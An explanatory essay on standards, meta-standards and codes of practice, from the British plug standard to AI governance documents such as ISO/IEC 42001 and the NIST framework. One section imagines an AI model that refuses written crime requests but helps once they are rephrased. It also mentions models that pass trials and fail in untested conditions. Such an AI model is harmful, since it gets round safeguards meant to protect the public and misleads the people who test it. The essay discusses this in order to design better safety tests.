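# Codes of practice and meta-standards in AI safety governance

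## Standards, codes of practice and how they come to bind

A standard is a document that sets rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. It is not binding in itself. Most standards cover products and materials, such as shipping containers or structural steel, but some cover how an organisation manages its work. A code of practice recommends ways of working, and often explains how to meet a legal duty that the law states only in general terms. Governments and companies now use both in AI safety governance, the laws, standards and company rules meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. One example is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025.

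Neither kind of document has legal force of its own, but a manufacturer that ignores the relevant one may be unable to sell its product. The mechanism behind this is much older than AI and is easier to see in a more ordinary product.

### What the terms mean

Trade law has its own way of distinguishing standards from technical regulations, set out in the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a 1995 treaty that restrains governments from using product rules to keep out foreign goods. Under its first annex, a technical regulation lays down a product's characteristics or how manufacturers are to make it, and compliance is mandatory. A standard can have exactly the same content, but compliance is not mandatory and a recognised body has approved it. A table of pin dimensions is therefore a standard when a standards body (an organisation that writes and publishes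 standards) issues it, and becomes a technical regulation if a government orders manufacturers to follow it.

Engineers work from a different text, ISO/IEC Guide 2, the shared vocabulary of two international standards bodies. Its definition, listed under *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, an online dictionary of technical terms, also requires the document to be based on consensus. The treaty dropped that condition and explicitly covers documents not based on consensus. In other respects the treaty is narrower. It leaves out services and uses "standard" only for voluntary documents, while Guide 2 allows a standard to be mandatory. People who argue about whether an AI document is "really" a standard are often using different definitions.

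The treaty's annex has no entry for "code of practice". Electropedia's *code of practice* (2013) records the Guide 2 definition, which is a document that recommends practices or procedures for designing, making, installing, maintaining or using equipment, structures or products. It may be a standard, part of a standard, or neither. The term doesn't indicate who wrote the document or how.

### A plug, from the committee to the laboratory

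The three-pin British plug follows the standard BS 1363. In July 1944 a committee planning for post-war building proposed a single plug and socket for all household purposes, with a fuse inside the plug, to replace round-pin designs that did not fit one another's sockets. The standard came out in 1947. At this stage a committee mostly contributes numbers. In the current version, the centres of the two live pins are 22.2 millimetres apart, and each pin is at least 9.5 millimetres from the edge of the plug, which helps to keep fingers away from the current. The earth pin is longer than the others, so it connects first and disconnects last.

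BSI, the British national standards body, publishes BS 1363. National bodies of this sort also send people to the committees of larger organisations:

- ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, works across most fields and had over 24,000 international standards by the count of Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023), in *Repurposing the Wheel*.
- The IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, does the same for electrical and electronic technology.
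- CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, write standards for Europe.
- ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is the third of the main European bodies and began with telecommunications.

ISO and the IEC have run a joint committee on information technology since 1987, and it has a subcommittee for AI. Under the joint committee's procedure as described in ISO/IEC (1994), a draft became an international standard if at least 75% of the national bodies that voted approved it. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) points out that consensus in these organisations does not mean unanimity, and small changes of wording are often enough to persuade objectors.

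After a standard is published, firms still have to adopt it, and they do not always do so. In 1986 the IEC published a standard for a plug that it hoped many countries would adopt, but by March 2025 only South Africa and Paraguay had introduced national standards based on it. Countries that already had millions of sockets installed had little reason to change.

British manufacturers, by contrast, had every reason to follow the dimensions in BS 1363, since a plug that does not fit the socket is worthless. Cihon calls standards of this sort "network standards". Each user gains when others use the same one, so they need little policing. The fuse, however, costs money and is hidden from the buyer, and a maker who skimps on it saves a little while somebody else bears the risk of fire. Cihon calls rules like that "enforced standards", because they need an institution that checks and penalises.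 BS 1363 contains both kinds of rule. Counterfeit plugs look right and carry the right markings, but some have a fake fuse inside.

Somebody therefore has to test the plugs. Testing is one form of conformity assessment, which ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". Inspection, audit and certification are others. ISO/IEC also classifies assessments by who does them. In a first-party assessment, the maker or a consultant under the maker's control does the work. A second-party assessor has an interest in using the product, such as a purchaser or a regulator acting for consumers. A third-party assessor is independent of the maker and has no interest in using the product.

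Electrium, a Siemens company, has a laboratory at Hindley Green in Wigan that tests plugs. The laboratory's *Schedule of Accreditation* (2025), from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), lists the tests it is accredited to perform. These include tests of 13-amp plugs under the 2023 edition of BS 1363, except for six clauses and an annex. Accreditation is typically this narrow. It covers particular tests in a particular edition of a standard, and does not give a laboratory general authority to declare plugs safe.

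This last step, in which one organisation vouches for the organisation that does the testing, is called accreditation. Gaia-X's *Accreditation* reproduces the ISO/IEC definition, under which accreditation is a third-party statement that an assessment body has shown itself competent, impartial and consistent in specific tasks. Laboratories are accredited against another standard, ISO/IEC 17025, which UKAS applies to laboratories that test plugs, sockets and much other electrical equipment. Accreditation does not make an in-house laboratory independent. If Electrium's laboratory tested Electrium's own plugs, the result would still be a first-party assessment, even if an outsider had examined the laboratory's competence.

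Other accreditation bodies vouch for UKAS. They evaluate one another against a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) announced at its launch on 1 January 2026 that it had replaced two older international associations and taken over this system of peer evaluation. Although the chain of checks ends with these peers, governments still rely on it. Under the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a country deciding whether to accept foreign test results has to take accreditation into account as a sign that the foreign laboratory is competent.

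### How a voluntary document comes to bind

The obligation to make plugs to BS 1363 came from legislation, not from any of these steps. Under *The Plugs and Sockets etc. (Safety) Regulations 1994*, as originally made, every type of standard plug needed approval from an approval body, normally on the ground that it conformed to BS 1363. Approvals lasted at most seven years. The Health and Safety Executive's circular to its inspectors, *The plugs and sockets etc (safety) regulations 1994*, adds that most household appliances had to come with an approved plug already fitted. Manufacturers and importers had until February 1995 to comply, and shops had a year longer. BSI, which published the standard, was also one of the bodies that could grant approvals.

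A government that borrows a standard can still be more lenient or stricter than it, as the 1994 Regulations show. They were more lenient in allowing approval of a plug of unorthodox construction if it was equally safe, or if inspection and testing showed that it was reasonably safe in use. They were stricter about failed samples. BS 1363 let a maker pass on a re-test after a sample had failed, but the Regulations disregarded that concession, so a type of plug with one failed sample did not conform.

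Lawyers call this technique incorporation by reference, and it is common enough that Guide 2 provides for it. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, from the Croatian standards body HZN, sets out a version of Guide 2 in which a technical regulation may state its requirements directly or refer to a standard, a technical specification or a code of practice. Treaties also do this, as in Cihon's example of the convention on safety of life at sea, which refers to ISO product standards.

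O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, writing about AI when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, describe the usual American sequence. Safety specialists in an industry informally converge on good practice, a private standards body turns some of it into a standard, and a legislature or agency later writes the standard into law. This spares legislators technical judgements they are badly placed to make, and a standards body can revise its text faster than a legislature can. The three also acknowledge drawbacks to this process. Industry employees fill many of the committee seats, the public has little say, and a copy of a standard often costs hundreds of dollars, although Americans can read those incorporated into federal regulations for free.

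Contracts can make a standard binding without legislation. If a buyer writes "to BS 1363" into an order, a supplier who delivers something else is in breach. Large customers can spread a standard through a whole supply chain this way, and Cihon mentions ISO 9001, on quality management, as a standard that eases contracting across borders. Certification can also spread because it improves a firm's reputation. ISO 14001, on environmental management, had over 360,000 certifications in 171 countries in 2017, even though the whole process could cost more than $100,000 per facility. Cihon attributes much of its appeal to firms' wish to look good to environmental regulators.

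Without passing a regulation, governments can also make a standard compulsory for any firm that wants their business by accepting bids only from firms that meet it. Trade law covers the purchasing specifications that government bodies draw up for their own needs under a separate agreement on procurement, rather than under the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*.

Courts can give weight to a standard after the event. In a negligence case, the judge or jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what competent firms in the trade do. A firm that fell short of the standard will need to explain why. This evidence is not conclusive, because a court may decide that the whole trade was careless or that the firm had a good reason to depart from the standard. Regulators can reason in a similar way. O'Keefe and colleagues report that the US Federal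 Trade Commission has repeatedly hinted that following independent standards for AI may help a company show that it has obeyed the laws the Commission enforces.

The remaining route is a legal presumption, which rewards compliance with a standard without requiring it. Under the trade treaty, if a country adopts a technical regulation for a recognised purpose such as health or safety, and the regulation accords with international standards, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless they can show otherwise. A government may still adopt a different rule, but it must be ready to defend it. EU law offers companies a similar presumption through harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request.

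These routes differ a good deal in force. A contract binds only the people who sign it, and a court rules on what reasonable care required only after the accident has happened. When a statute refers to a standard, the standard binds everyone the statute covers, so any mistake in it affects them all.

### The missing test

Each of these routes is useful only if the document contains something worth enforcing. The plug standard does, because engineers understand the hazards of a plug, shock and fire, and the committee could tie each to a measurement. For example, a 13-amp fuse must blow within 20 seconds when it carries 50 amps. Any competent laboratory can run that test and get the same result, and a few samples are a fair guide to the rest of the production line.

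Standards committees have no equivalent test for a highly capable AI model, because experts do not agree on what evidence would show that such a model is safe. A plug does one job in one kind of socket, whereas people use general-purpose models in ways their developers never tried. A model may also behave well in a thousand trials only because the trials did not include the conditions under which it would fail.

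Narayanan and colleagues gave two reasons in 2023 why AI standards had been slow to appear. Without an agreed definition of AI, people struggled to agree on measures and metrics for it. The technology also changed so fast, and varied so much across applications, that a standard for one design might soon be useless or might not fit others. Their report drew on workshops about older industries, in which speakers on American workplace safety said that a new federal standard could take 10 to 12 years. A reader's reply to O'Keefe and colleagues argued that standards are good at spreading established practice from the leading firms to the rest, but much less good at influencing the leaders, which in AI are the firms building the most capable models.

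A committee in this position can wait for the science or write a different kind of rule. O'Keefe and colleagues lean towards the second option when they propose standards for organisations as well as for systems. Such standards can be quite demanding without specifying any tests. They would require a company to search for safety problems in good faith, and the company could not conclude that its system was safe just because it had completed a checklist.

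The plug's history includes rules that don't apply directly to the product. ISO/IEC 17025 covers how laboratories work, whatever they test, and ISO/IEC 17011 covers how the bodies that accredit them work. Britain has a standard, BS 0, on how to draft British Standards. ISO and the IEC publish *ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies*, which supports the WTO's code for standards bodies. All of these documents set rules for other documents, or for the people who write and apply them. A committee with no agreed test for a safe model can still set rules for whoever writes the tests and checks the results.

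## What makes a document a standard for other standards

BS 0 sets requirements for British Standards, including BS 1363, which sets requirements for plugs. This makes BS 0 a meta-standard, a document whose requirements apply to other standards or rules, or to the bodies that write or check them. A treaty, an ISO procedure and a purchaser's handbook could all qualify, because the definition depends on what the requirements apply to, not on who wrote the document or whether it has legal force.

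A document is usually a standard for other standards if nobody could comply with it unless other standards existed. A rule that the live pins of a plug must be 22.2 millimetres apart doesn't meet this test, because a manufacturer could follow it and an inspector could measure the gap without any other standard. BS 0 does, because it has no application until somebody drafts a standard.

The test can give the wrong answer in two cases. A regulation consisting only of the words "plugs must meet BS 1363" would be empty without BS 1363, yet it is a rule about plugs, because it uses that standard without imposing anything on it. The second case is a document that requires an organisation to write its own rules. An organisation that has written none is still bound by the document and is in breach of it. It is therefore safer to go through a document clause by clause and cross out every requirement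 about writing, revising or checking another set of rules. If hardly anything is left, the document is a meta-standard. Often a good deal is left, and the document is a mixture.

### Four kinds of meta-standard

Some meta-standards regulate how people write standards. ISO and the IEC work under a rulebook called the Directives, whose rules apply to standards on any subject, including AI. The ISO/IEC (2026) edition of Part 1 gives the two organisations a single set of procedures for the first time, covering proposals, drafts, votes, appeals and maintenance. A circular from ISO (2026) explains the main changes, which apply from 5 October 2026. A project lapses if it is not approved within 36 months, though an international standard can get one extension of up to a year. A vote against a draft does not count unless the voter adds technical comments.

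Other meta-standards regulate what a standard must contain. ISO's fullest example covers management system standards, which require an organisation to set its own objectives and procedures and to review them. These include ISO 9001 on quality, ISO 14001 on the environment and ISO 45001 on health and safety at work. Many firms want to run one system that satisfies several of these standards, which is awkward if each uses different headings and defines "risk" differently. ISO therefore gives them a shared structure, with fixed clause numbers and titles, a core of identical text, and common definitions. Under the rules in ISO (2021), every management system standard that contains requirements must use this structure, while those that only give guidance have more leeway.

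A committee that wants to write such a standard starts with a justification study, which covers who needs the standard, who is known to oppose it, and whether it could become a barrier to trade. ISO's technical management board must approve the study before the members vote on the proposal. The committee then takes the shared text and fills in the blanks, marked "XXX" in a draft of ISO's guidance for writers, with the name of its subject, such as energy or food safety. It can add requirements, provided they do not contradict or undermine the shared ones. During drafting, the shared text appears in blue and the committee's own in black. The committee may change shared text that cannot work for its subject, but it must justify the deviation in a report when it submits the draft, and again with the final text.

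The 2021 rules also bar any management system standard from including specifications, test methods or performance levels for the products or services of the organisation that uses it. ISO 9001 therefore cannot specify how strong a bolt should be, which is a matter for a standard on bolts. According to ISO's 2026 circular, the rules for management system standards have been reorganised, but committees still develop the standards in the same way.

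Because these standards share a structure, a change to the shared text, or an error in it, spreads to the standards that use it. iTeh Standards' *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* describes a draft revision that requires organisations to determine whether climate change is relevant to their management system. DNV's *The draft ISO 9001:2026 has been released* reports that the 2026 draft of ISO 9001 incorporates climate amendments made in 2024. A factory that wants only a quality certificate now has to consider climate change too.

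ISO 9001 has to follow the shared structure, but it is also a meta-standard, because it requires each organisation to write rules for itself. Castka and Corbett (2013), in *Management Systems Standards*, trace it to the 1980s, when large manufacturers were moving from inspecting incoming parts to inspecting how their suppliers worked. Suppliers then faced separate audits and paperwork for each customer. A single standard, which an outside auditor could check once for all customers, would reduce that burden. Since the standard had to suit every kind of firm, from steel mills to sandwich shops, it could not set detailed performance levels. The auditor instead reads the firm's own documented procedures and checks whether the staff follow them. Castka and Corbett point out that the certificate strictly does not cover the quality of the goods, although customers naturally expect a firm with adequate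 procedures to produce decent ones.

The last kind of meta-standard covers the people who check compliance. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to be competent and impartial, but a laboratory that fully complies can still accurately report the result of a useless test, because it relies on a written test method. Whoever writes the method can at least make the laboratory's job possible. ISO/IEC 17007 gives guidance for this purpose on drafting requirements and test methods suitable for conformity assessment (ISO/IEC, 2026).

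### Two meanings of "meta"

The management scholar Uzumeri called ISO 9001 a "metastandard" in 1997. In a passage that Castka and Corbett quote, Uzumeri described the writing of metastandards as the key breakthrough in standardising management practice, and ISO 9001 as arguably the most influential of them. A metastandard in this sense guides the design of management systems, and each firm sets its own rules under it. By the end of 2012, more than 1.1 million organisations had adopted the ISO 9000 family.

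Political scientists who write about "meta-governance" mostly study control over the organisations that set standards. Fransen (2015), in *The politics of meta-governance in transnational private sustainability governance*, defines it broadly as "the governance of governance". It is needed when several private bodies write rules for the same goods, as has happened with coffee, cocoa, tea and timber. Shoppers cannot tell the labels apart, and a producer may face contradictory requirements or pay to meet several standards. Donors end up funding several organisations that do similar work. Standards bodies may also lower their requirements to attract firms that find the stricter ones expensive.

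"Meta-regulation" is a related term that means the regulation of self-regulation. A public authority can do this by approving private schemes for a legal purpose or by publishing comparisons of them. Governments can also set conditions through their purchasing. In Fransen's account, however, governments have mostly limited themselves to funding and encouragement where goods cross borders, partly because stronger intervention may count as protectionism under trade law. Non-governmental organisations carry out most meta-regulation.

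Standard-setters can be controlled without a meta-standard. Derkx's *Meta-governance in the Realm of Voluntary Sustainability Standards* describes how six organisations concerned with working conditions in clothing factories joined forces in 2003. They merged their codes into one draft and, where the codes differed, chose the provision that gave workers the most protection. They could not agree on how to verify compliance. A trial in Turkey attracted only seven brands and six factories, and the draft code never became final, although other organisations borrowed from it.

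This was meta-governance, since the six were trying to coordinate their own standard-setting, but the code they drafted was an ordinary one because its requirements applied to factories. ISO 9001 is the reverse case, a meta-standard that controls no standards body. A definition based on what the requirements apply to includes documents from both literatures but excludes coordination through meetings, persuasion or money, however effective.

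### Four AI documents

*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) places ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in its standards layer, between the laws above and the assessment procedures below. The two documents differ when compared clause by clause.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023 as the first management system standard for AI, is a meta-standard with a small direct part. Most of it requires an organisation to make and check its own rules by writing an AI policy, setting objectives, defining a procedure for assessing risks and auditing the whole arrangement. One direct requirement is to assess how an AI system could affect individuals and society, which would make sense even in an organisation with no other rules, although the organisation still designs the method. An annex lists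 controls on matters such as data and documentation, but an organisation may leave a control out if it can justify the omission.

ISO/IEC 42001 also follows the shared structure. ISO bans test methods and performance levels from management system standards, so the standard could not contain a pass mark for a company's model even if experts agreed on one. The pass mark would have to go into a separate standard. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 therefore does not show whether a particular model is safe, and revising the standard within the present rules would not change that.

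NIST's framework, from January 2023, is closer to an even mixture of direct recommendations and recommendations about an organisation's own rules. It groups them under four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. Most of "govern" concerns an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures. "Measure" includes evaluating a particular system for safety, security and bias, which a developer could do without any policy in place. NIST lets each organisation choose its measures and decide how much risk to tolerate, so even the direct recommendations tend to involve writing more rules. The framework is voluntary, with no penalty for ignoring it, and complying with it means little more than using it.

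A single company's safety framework is not a meta-standard, though people often discuss it alongside documents that are. A typical clause commits the company not to release a model with a certain dangerous ability until certain safeguards are in place. This clause governs a model and the people who release it, and the company could break it even if no other rules existed. A framework may also include small-scale meta-rules about itself, such as who can amend it. A law that requires every developer to publish a framework is a meta-standard, because it sets requirements for another set of rules.

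The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, published in October 2023, is mainly an ordinary code of practice, though it contains one short meta-standard. It lists eleven broad actions for organisations that develop advanced AI and leaves most of the detail to them. Testing a system before release, reporting its limitations and helping users to identify AI-generated content are direct duties, and their loose wording does not make them rules about rules. The meta-standard is the action that calls on organisations to develop and disclose policies for managing risk. Another action encourages them to support international technical standards and adopt them where appropriate, but it sets no condition on what those standards contain.

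### A safety test that every model passes

A standards body could follow all of its procedural rules and still produce a poor safety test for AI models. It could announce the project, invite everyone affected, answer each comment, hear an appeal, reach consensus and finish within 36 months. The resulting test might pass any model that refuses at least 90 out of 100 written requests for help with a crime. Every model on the market would pass, including one that gives the same help as soon as the user rephrases the request.

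A standards committee can follow every rule and still adopt a worthless test, though the procedure has benefits even then. Those affected can object, and the record shows what they said and how the committee replied. Competent laboratories will get much the same score for the same model, so buyers can compare results. When somebody discovers that rephrasing gets around the test, there is an established way to reopen the document.

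A test that every product passes may still be useful. Every plug on sale might pass the fuse test because every maker fits a proper fuse. Engineers can still trust the test because they can give the laboratory a plug with a fake fuse and confirm that it fails. This suggests adding a rule to the meta-standard that a committee may not publish a safety test until at least one unsafe model has failed it.

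That rule would have stopped the imaginary test if the committee had tried it on the model that gives way to rephrasing. But the committee would first have needed another way to know that the model was unsafe. Researchers can partly solve this problem by deliberately training a model to misbehave and using it as the fake fuse. If the model fails, the test can detect that particular fault. This doesn't show whether the test would detect a fault the researchers had not thought of.

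A rule about what a standard contains is more useful here than a rule about procedure. It can require a stated pass mark, an estimate of how often the test gives the wrong answer, and evidence that something has failed the test. But the committee still chooses the pass mark, and O'Keefe and colleagues observed that industry employees fill many of the seats on such committees. Members who want an easy test can vote for one without breaching any procedure. A meta-standard can require them to publish their reasons, which critics can then examine, but it can't make up for knowledge that the whole committee lacks.

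### What governs the meta-standard

If a sound procedure can produce a bad standard, it can also produce a bad meta-standard, and it is natural to want further rules to guard against that. The Directives are already part of such a chain of rules. ISO/IEC present them as a way to safeguard six principles for international standards that a World Trade Organization committee defined, including transparency, openness and consensus. That committee works under a treaty between governments. The Directives also partly regulate themselves, because they include provisions for their own amendment.

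The chain of standards has no logical end, since one can always ask which rule governs the last one. In practice, it ends with somebody who has the power to accept or reject the result, though their decision may still be wrong.

Law is the most familiar end to a chain of standards that govern other standards. When a legislature writes a standard into law, as Britain did for plugs, the courts settle disputes about what it means. Legislators have the authority to end an argument, but they seldom know enough to judge a test method.

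A regulator can examine a standard more closely. The European Commission, for instance, decides whether to cite a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, and without that citation the standard gives companies no legal presumption of conformity. This review can stop a poor standard if the regulator employs people who can recognise one. Otherwise, the regulator will probably check only whether the committee followed its procedure, and the imaginary safety test would be approved.

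Buyers can also end the chain by refusing to accept a certificate. Large customers gave ISO 9001 much of its force, and they could remove that force by returning to their own audits. Market pressure works poorly against hidden faults that harm other people, such as a fake fuse, and the gravest risks from AI are likely to be of this kind.

The final check in accreditation is peer review. Peers understand the work better than a legislature or a customer would, but they also have similar interests and may themselves be assessed the next year, so they face some pressure to be lenient.

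Where none of these has enough authority, several meta-standards may compete. Fransen found this in agriculture, where coalitions with different ideas of sustainable production had created rival programmes for the same crops and issues. Most researchers had treated ISEAL, an alliance of sustainability standards bodies, as the only organisation overseeing the field. The rival programmes were supposed to solve a lack of coordination among standards, but they were not coordinated with each other. Fransen's evidence comes from two commodities, so it does not show that every field will develop this way. Derkx also notes that having many schemes can encourage innovation and makes it harder for the regulated firms to capture the whole system. AI also has several bodies that could set its leading meta-standard, including ISO and the IEC, NIST and the G7. A legislature or regulator can choose between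 them for its own territory, but no institution can make that choice for every country.

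## International codes for the bodies that write standards

For product standards, at least, governments have agreed on a minimum procedure that the bodies writing them should follow. This procedure, known as the Code of Good Practice, is the third annex to the World Trade Organization's treaty on technical barriers to trade. Because the code is mainly meant to keep standards from obstructing trade, it covers announcements, drafts and comments in some detail but hardly addresses whether a standard works.

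### The WTO code, clause by clause

The code has 17 clauses, lettered A to Q. The first three cover definitions and how a body joins. The others would each apply at some stage if, for example, BSI revised the British plug standard.

BSI would have to announce the work in the programme that clause J requires a standards body to publish at least every six months. The programme lists the standards the body is preparing and those it has adopted since the last programme. The body must also notify an information centre run by ISO and the IEC, so a plug maker in Malaysia can learn of the revision without following the British trade press. Under clause K, bodies should join or work with ISONET, ISO's information network.

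Clause F would also require BSI to base its standard on an international one if that exists or is nearly complete, unless the international standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. The clause gives insufficient protection, climate, geography and fundamental technological problems only as examples of valid reasons, so a country could still argue that the IEC's international plug is inappropriate because it does not fit existing sockets. Clause G requires a body to help write international standards as far as its resources allow, if possible through a single delegation for each country. Under clause H, a body must make every effort to avoid duplicating the work of others and to reach a national consensus.

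The code would also limit the new standard's content. Clause D bars BSI from treating imported plugs less favourably than British ones, or one foreign country's plugs less favourably than another's. Clause E forbids unnecessary obstacles to trade, including unintended ones. Under Clause I, requirements should be based on performance rather than design wherever appropriate. The fuse test in BS 1363 is a performance requirement, whereas a rule that fuse wire be made of a certain alloy would be a design requirement and would shut out a maker with a better material.

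Once BSI had a draft, clause L would give interested parties in any WTO country at least 60 days to comment, though a body can shorten this if an urgent problem of safety, health or the environment arises. Clause M entitles them to a copy of the draft, and the price, apart from delivery, must be the same for foreigners and locals. Under clause N the body must take the comments into account, but it has to reply only if asked, and only to comments sent through another standards body that has accepted the code. The Malaysian plug maker would need to send its comments through such a body to be owed a reply. The remaining clauses require the body to publish the standard promptly, supply copies on equal terms, and make an objective effort to resolve complaints from other accepting bodies about how the code is working.

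BSI could do all of this and leave every word of its draft unchanged.

### What acceptance means

To accept the code or withdraw from it, a body notifies the information centre in Geneva, giving its name, address and field of work. Government and private bodies can accept it at national, local or regional level. Clause B does not list international bodies, so the code does not cover ISO, although clause F requires the bodies it does cover to use ISO's standards. The six principles that a WTO committee defined for international standards partly fill this gap.

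The legal obligations fall on governments. A WTO member must ensure that its central government standards bodies accept and comply with the code. It must take the reasonable measures available to it to ensure that local, regional and private bodies do the same, and must not require or encourage them to act against the code. These duties apply whether or not a body has accepted the code, so a government may have to answer for a private body that ignores it. *Factual Comparison Between the Annex 3 of the WTO/TBT Agreement* (1994), by the secretariat of GATT, the trade system that preceded the WTO, explains that another country can start a dispute if the results are unsatisfactory and its trade interests suffer significantly.

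Ministers also decided that WTO members should review the code's operation at least once a year. For each review, the WTO secretariat provides a list, by country, of the bodies that have accepted the code, and another of those that have joined or left since the previous review. The first list appears as an annex to documents such as the WTO's *Twenty-Second Annual Review of the Implementation and Operation of the TBT Agreement* (2017). The number of bodies listed is a poor guide to the code's reach, because governments' duties also cover bodies that have not accepted the code.

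### Two codes for the same bodies

The cover note to the July 1990 draft of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, from the Uruguay Round of trade talks, reports that a large majority favoured including a code but at least one delegation opposed it. The note does not identify the delegation or give its reasons. The draft required governments to report which standards bodies had accepted the code, whereas the final text gives that task to the bodies.

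ISO and the IEC were meanwhile preparing a code of their own, Guide 59. To avoid confusing standards bodies that might want to sign up to the treaty's version, ISO/IEC said they would not seek statements of adherence to Guide 59 for the time being. In May 1994 the trade committee asked for a comparison of the two texts, and the secretariat listed 14 differences. The main ones are these:

| | WTO code | ISO/IEC Guide 59 (1994) |
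|---|---|---|
| Bodies covered | National, local and regional bodies, whether or not they work by consensus | Bodies at any level, including international ones, that work by consensus |
| Announcing work | A programme at least every six months | Timely notice in suitable media |
| Comments on drafts | At least 60 days | A reasonable opportunity, with no fixed period |
| Appeals, periodic revision and records | No provision | Detailed guidelines |
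| Enforcement | WTO disputes between governments | None |

The WTO code has stricter rules on informing outsiders, and Guide 59 has more on how a committee should reach its decision. None of the 14 differences concerns evidence that a standard achieves its purpose. ISO and the IEC still publish Guide 59, now as recommended practices for national bodies.

BS 0 is a national counterpart to both. It applies only to British Standards, so it can cover drafting in more detail than a treaty that has to suit every kind of standards body.

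### ISEAL's code for sustainability standards

Organisations that certify coffee, timber or fish as sustainable have a more demanding code. It comes from ISEAL, the International Social and Environmental Accreditation and Labelling Alliance, whose members include the Forest Stewardship Council and the Rainforest Alliance. According to Fransen, ISEAL grew out of discussions in 1999 among standards organisations, campaign groups and academics. The standards organisations wanted to learn from one another and to have someone represent them to governments and international institutions.

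ISEAL has merged its separate codes on standard-setting, assurance and impacts into one. A steering group and a technical committee oversaw the work, and ISEAL consulted the public in 2022 and 2023 before its board approved the text on 29 November 2023. The current version, 1.1, makes only minor changes and came into effect on 1 September 2025. The next full review is due by March 2028. In Content Engine's *ISEAL Code Launch Shows What to Expect from Credible Sustainability Systems* (2024), ISEAL's innovations director, Patrick Mallet, presents the code as preparation for new legal requirements on company due diligence and sustainability claims.

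Its rules on standard-setting go well beyond the WTO's. A new standard needs two rounds of public consultation and a revision needs one. The organisation must publish all the comments, or accurate summaries, and explain how it considered each material issue. It must try to reach groups that seldom take part. Voting thresholds must prevent any one group from controlling the decision. A standard's requirements must be auditable and at least as strict as local law. Anyone can read the drafts and the final standard for free.

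The code also requires evidence of results, which the WTO code does not. Each organisation must write down its goals, how it expects its activities to achieve them, and its major assumptions. It must then study whether the activities are working as expected and whether the scheme does any unintended harm, and publish at least one result on each topic every five years. Some studies must use methods that help separate the scheme's effect from other causes.

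A member must pass an evaluation to gain the status of "ISEAL Code Compliant". ISEAL contracts independent evaluators, who review the member's documents and decide whether it complies. A member with shortcomings must correct them by a deadline, and an ISEAL committee handles disputes. ISEAL paused these evaluations while members adapted to the new code and planned to resume them in the last quarter of 2025. Evaluators can confirm from documents that a member published its comments and replies, but a document review is a weaker check on whether the replies were fair.

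### ISEAL's rivals

Fransen interviewed 35 people in standards organisations, companies, campaign groups and government, and followed four schemes that competed with ISEAL in coffee and cocoa.

The Common Code for the Coffee Community (4C) began in 2003 as a dialogue between coffee roasters, growers and campaign groups, convened by a German development agency. It set a baseline that farmers could meet before moving on to a stricter label. Large brands counted 4C coffee towards their sustainability targets, which made it look more like a cheap substitute for the stricter labels than a step towards them. By 2009 Tchibo and Nestlé had put over 500,000 tons through 4C, while the stricter labels Utz and Fairtrade had certified 306,000 and 165,000 tons.

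In 2011 the Danish standards body proposed a European standard for sustainable cocoa. ISEAL lobbied against it, arguing that it would be weaker than the existing labels and that the process would leave people out. CEN went ahead in 2012, and ISEAL and its members then took part in the consultation.

Large buyers backed the other two rivals. Retailers including Wal-Mart and Carrefour ran the Global Social Compliance Programme, which scored sustainability standards against reference documents. It offered ISEAL a formal link under which all ISEAL members would have been scored. ISEAL declined, but the two later agreed to use a shared source of data. The Dutch Sustainable Trade Initiative, which had 105 million euros from the Dutch government, planned talks to reduce overlaps between the coffee labels, and one of its representatives wanted to keep them in a room until they agreed.

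Fransen attributes these rivalries to what each group wanted. Food brands needed a secure supply of beans and saw competing labels as a delay. Retailers wanted to protect their reputations and needed an easy way to compare labels. ISEAL's members wanted to protect their labels' credibility and distinctive features. Because ISEAL depends on its members, it could not tell buyers which label was best. A procedural code could not have settled such a disagreement.

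### Does an open procedure make better standards?

Openness has two different defences. One is that people accept rules more readily if they had a say in them, which may be true even of poor rules. The other is that openness improves the rules themselves. Spelled out, this second argument has four premises:

1. If a standards body publishes its drafts and invites comments, a fair cross-section of the people affected will respond.
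2. Their comments will tell the committee things it did not know, or push back against powerful members.
3. The committee will adopt the comments that improve the standard and turn down the rest.
4. A standard that is better on paper will do more good in practice.

The most direct test is *Effects of stakeholder input on voluntary sustainability standards* (van der Ven, 2022), a study of 7,945 public comments on eight standards, covering products from farmed trout to jewellery. Two research assistants classified each comment by who sent it and what it asked for, then compared it with the next version of the standard. They counted a change if the relevant passage had taken up the comment's wording or its whole meaning.

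The respondents were unrepresentative. Forty percent of the comments were anonymous, and companies and industry associations sent 66% of the rest. Non-governmental organisations sent 11% of all comments, and government officials, journalists and members of the public together sent less than 1%.

Most comments did not push in any direction, as the following figures show:

| What the comment asked for | Share of all comments | Share that led to a change |
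|---|---|---|
| Nothing (agreed with the draft) | 40% | almost none |
| Clearer wording | 23% | 14.2% |
| A weaker standard | 11% | 28.4% |
| A stricter standard | 6% | 8.1% |

The rest were questions, requests to adapt a rule to a region, or comments that fitted no category. Overall, 7.8% of comments led to a change. This figure understates how responsive the committees were, because it includes comments that agreed with the draft and so required no change. Without those comments, the share is about 13%.

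Requests for clearer wording are the best evidence for the argument. They led to 256 changes, more than any other kind of request, and a farmer or auditor who points out that two terms overlap gives the committee useful information. But committees also made 240 changes after requests to weaken a standard, compared with 42 after requests to strengthen one. Requests to weaken still succeeded significantly more often when van der Ven controlled for who had sent them. Industry comments were less likely than others to lead to a change, except when they asked for something weaker. Small firms did somewhat better than other commenters, but about half of their successful comments also asked for a weaker rule.

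The Sustainable Agriculture Network's farm standard accounts for much of this, since it drew 6,844 of the comments and most of the anonymous ones. Even so, requests to weaken a standard had the highest success rate at five of the six organisations studied. The method cannot prove that a comment caused the change that followed it. It also misses private lobbying, which may have shaped the drafts before the public saw them.

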